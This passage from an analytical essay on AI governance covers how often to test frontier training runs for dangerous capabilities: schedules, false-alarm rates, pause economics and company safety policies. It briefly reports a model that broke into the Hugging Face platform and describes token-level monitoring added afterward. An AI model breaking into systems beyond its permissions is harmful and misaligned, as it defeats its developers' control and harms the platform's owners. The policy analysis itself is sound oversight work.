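A developer can't act on a signal until the next test reveals it. If the data doubles between tests, the last three tests in the example fall on days 15, 30 and 60. A skill that goes from nothing to fully working between days 35 and 50 wouldn't show up in the results until day 60. Starting the tests earlier wouldn't help, because the gap before the final test always covers half of the run.

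The table compares three ways to place 12 tests in the first 60 days. The fixed schedule tests every 5 days. The logarithmic schedule starts on day 1 and tests again each time the data has grown by 45 percent. The accelerating schedule starts on day 13, and each gap between tests is 20 percent shorter than the one before. The two middle columns assume that a precursor appears after 84 percent of the time to the capability's arrival and that the next test detects it.

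| Schedule | Longest gap | Lead if the skill arrives on day 60 | Lead if it arrives on day 28 | Compute for cooldowns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 5 days | 5 days | 3 days | 39 days' worth |
| Logarithmic | 19 days | none | none | 19 days' worth |
| Accelerating | 13 days | 9 days | none | 53 days' worth |

The last column assumes that each test has its own cooldown, lasting a tenth of the steps so far. Later tests need longer cooldowns, so the accelerating schedule would nearly double the compute used in the first 60 days. Averaging recent checkpoints takes far less compute, and a developer could reserve cooldowns for a few important tests. A cooldown that started on day 51 would also take about five days at the run's normal speed, more than half of the nine-day lead.

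A logarithmic schedule suits curve fitting because it spaces the tests evenly along the data axis of a log-log plot, where a power law is a straight line. Unless the steps are small, it is a poor way to catch an unexpected change late in training. If a precursor appears at 84 percent of the data at which the skill itself appears, the data can grow by at most about 19 percent between tests to guarantee a test between the two. This requires about 25 tests between day 1 and day 60.

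*When training AI, we should escalate the frequency of capability tests* (Hillebrandt, 2023) proposes shortening the intervals between tests exponentially once training passes 10²² operations, and stopping the run automatically if the tests find a discontinuity. This schedule makes sense if the danger lies beyond the abilities of existing models, since a run surpasses those abilities late. It works badly when a better dataset or algorithm makes the skill appear early, as in the day-28 column. For that case, Hillebrandt separately proposes pausing a run with a new dataset or algorithm at a small amount of compute and comparing the model with earlier ones.

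The starting point of 10²² operations is now low, because even the 8-billion-parameter LLM-jp-4 model used about 50 times as many. Automatic stops would also cause many false alarms, because scores often jump when the learning rate falls or the data mixture changes. Ignoring jumps at those moments would reduce the false alarms but could hide a real gain at the same time.

### How many alarms would be false

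Even an accurate monitor gives mostly false alarms if few runs reach the dangerous capability. Suppose a monitor warns in 90 percent of the runs that reach it and in 10 percent of those that don't. The table shows what happens in 1,000 runs.

| Runs that reach the capability | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 99 | 92% |
| 100 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
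| 300 | 270 | 70 | 21% |

Every row uses the same monitor. For cyberattacks, the leading developers' next runs probably resemble the last row more than the first, since some of their models already break into hardened test networks. For rarer hazards, the first row may be a closer match.

A false-alarm rate of 10 percent is a plausible assumption. Howe's combined alarm made no errors in 33 small blocked runs, but that result is compatible with a true rate of 9 percent. Frequent testing also raises the chance of a false alarm. If each test has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, 12 tests give an 11 percent chance of at least one.

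Whether to act on an alarm depends on the costs as well as the odds. If a response costs F and would prevent harm costing M, it is worthwhile when

probability that the alarm is correct > F / M

In the first row of the table, that probability is 9/108, or about 8 percent. Suppose the harm would mean a loss of 100 units, a two-week pause a loss of 2, and abandoning the run a loss of 20. Pausing is worthwhile at any probability above 2 percent, so the developer should pause even though the alarm is probably false. Abandoning the run is worthwhile only above 20 percent.

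If a second, independent test with the same error rates also gives an alarm, the probability rises to 45 percent, and abandoning the run becomes worthwhile too. A sensible policy therefore starts with cheap responses and saves expensive ones for confirmed alarms. Two tests of the same model often share weaknesses, such as similar questions or the same poor prompts, so a second alarm usually raises the probability by less than this.

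The same reasoning applies to the score at which a monitor should warn. A lower threshold gives earlier warnings and fewer misses but more false alarms, so it suits hazards where a miss is very harmful and the first response takes few resources.

The figures for these losses are guesses. Nobody can measure the harm from a catastrophe that hasn't happened, and a pause can do more harm than leaving computers idle. Anthropic argues in the introduction to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace and the world could become less safe. Competitors' behavior can therefore change both F and how much harm a pause prevents.

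### When current policies require tests

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI mostly tie their formal assessments to releases, the calendar or work done after pretraining. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, defines critical capability levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google fully assesses a new frontier model before its first external release, though it may exempt low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers.

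For later versions of a model, Google compares checkpoints, typically at the end of a post-training run, with the last one it fully assessed. It repeats the full assessment if the model's capabilities have improved enough to undermine the argument that its risks are acceptable. Google also says it assesses checkpoints throughout development as appropriate, but it sets no schedule for assessments during pretraining and no interval based on compute.

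Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4, has been in force since July 2026. It requires a Risk Report every three to six months, covering the company's models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. For a model used only inside the company, the deadline is 30 days after Anthropic determines that the model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has already analyzed.

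These are deadlines for publishing, and Anthropic can test more often. Still, the 60-day run in the example could start and finish between two Risk Reports.

In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework*, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the next month, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Such a rule would require a decision during training, but after pretraining has finished. The paper describes full safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments like those used in aviation, as an aspiration.

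The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, addresses timing more directly. Developers can sign it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories set trigger points for lighter tests throughout a model's life. These can be based on time, training compute or stage of development. Signatories also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their existing models have reached. They include a safety margin when judging whether a risk is acceptable. Developers choose the intervals between trigger points and the size of the margin. OpenAI (2026) has published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices align with the code and with a Californian law on frontier AI.

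### Safety margins and the end of the fourfold interval

A safety margin has to cover everything that could change before the next test. Google sets alert thresholds slightly below its critical levels, to flag that a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. Setting an alert threshold requires a short-range forecast of the model's capabilities, but Google publishes no formula or size for the margin. If capabilities are improving too fast for the margin, Google may test more often or adjust the threshold.

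Google may also adjust an alert threshold after a model reaches it, if the risks remain acceptable and the model still seems far from the critical level. This is a reasonable response to a false alarm, but it depends on judging how far the model is from the critical level. Forecasters have found that distance the hardest quantity to estimate near a sharp break.

Anthropic used to state its margins in numbers. Its first policy, from 2023, included a sixfold buffer in effective compute (compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms). For example, using three times the compute with algorithms three times as efficient gives nine times the effective compute. The 2024 version required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated post-training improvements. Combining a sixfold buffer with a fourfold interval would leave a factor of 1.5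 for errors.

A fourfold interval is shorter when progress is faster. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, a fourfold increase takes about seven and a half months, so the six-month limit comes first. If progress doubles in speed, to 81-fold a year, a fourfold increase takes less than four months.

Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer first. Looking back on the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) admits that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish the buffer, because its techniques could not make such predictions confidently. The best fine-tuning forecasts by Snell and colleagues, published later that year, also fell short of sixfold. Anthropic considered the risk minimal while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but added that quantitative predictions might become necessary. The 2024 policy required only informal estimates of how further scaling would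 affect performance.

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, and the current version has no compute-based interval or numerical buffer. Risk Reports replace them, and in these the company has to argue why it considers the remaining risks justified. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale. That weakens the company's earlier reason for not using a measured buffer.

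*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, concludes that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow. It also raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both points seem right. A numerical buffer that nobody can measure gives false comfort, but removing it removes a fixed point at which a developer has to stop and test.

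### A policy built on forecasts

METR's draft relies on forecasting more than the companies' policies do. It starts with inexpensive benchmarks and sets scores that a model has to stay below. The developer fits scaling laws to forecast how much training compute its models would need to exceed those scores, and regularly shares the forecasts with its chief executive and staff. Every three to six months, it gives an outside auditor its scaling laws or estimated dates.

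Stricter rules apply once a model passes any of the scores. The developer repeats a full evaluation whenever a model has at least four times the effective compute of the last one evaluated, and at least every six months. Before scaling up a leading model, the developer also has to write a safety case showing that the larger model won't pass a hazardous threshold without the necessary safeguards. A third party has to approve the case, and the developer may not train beyond what the approved case allows.

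For short training runs, this is the most useful part of the draft, because the developer makes the decision before the run begins. But the safety case depends on projections, so a misleading proxy or a sharp break in the trend can undermine it.

The draft partly avoids this by looking for easier tasks that the dangerous capability requires. A model that can't do them, even after serious elicitation, very likely lacks the capability. This argument depends on choosing tasks that the capability really does require. Liu, Sun and colleagues found that 22 of 76 combined skills appeared before at least one of the simpler skills that seemed to make them up. METR describes many of the draft's details as illustrative and warns that its stricter rules may not be adequate for the most advanced developers.

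### What happened when a threshold came into view

OpenAI's experience with its Astra model shows how a developer can notice a capability threshold too late to forecast when a model will reach it. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that, after preliminary tests, it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. The model already existed, so the tests gave no warning before it was built, even if they caught the capability immediately. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements and slowed Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards.

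Constantin reports that by August 18, OpenAI had paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning and put its largest frontier run on hold. It had also introduced monitoring that checks every token a model processes and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. This adds about 20 percent to the compute needed. The monitoring doesn't predict what a later model will be able to do, but it can limit the damage when a forecast fails. OpenAI had not been running it on the model that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, because the company had underestimated that model.

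Independent confirmation took much longer. AISI published its results supporting the Critical rating almost four months after OpenAI's first announcement. A developer that waited for such evidence before acting would need a far longer lead time than the 42 days in the example.

Anthropic has also used a pause to gain time, announcing on November 30, 2026, that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Pausing releases protects the public from misuse of a new model but does less to reduce the risks of developing and using that model inside the company.

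### Whether to test often during training

Frequent tests can catch a sharp gain that falls between releases, and they matter more when a model could cause harm before its release. A short automated test on a checkpoint uses little compute compared with training, but a thorough test takes much longer. In 2024, Anthropic finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and some of the tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step. The company concluded that the three-month schedule had led teams to put frequency ahead of thoroughness and better methods, and extended the interval to six months.

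If three months was too short for a thorough evaluation, a developer can't do one every five days. More automation since then has probably helped with tasks that a computer can score, such as hacking exercises. It helps less with biology, where the most informative trials involve people and can take most of a year.

The cooldown and post-training usually add ability, so a low score partway through training is weak evidence that a model is safe. A high score is much stronger evidence of danger, provided that the test is sound. Developers should therefore use quick tests during training to decide when to test more thoroughly, not to declare a model safe.

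In the 60-day example, the developer could run a short automated test on averaged checkpoints every two or three days. It could run full tests, with a cooldown and the planned post-training, whenever the data had grown by half or a short test showed an unexpected gain. It would run the full tests again after the real post-training. The developer should also decide on its first response before the run starts, since four days of deciding would use up almost half of a nine-day lead.
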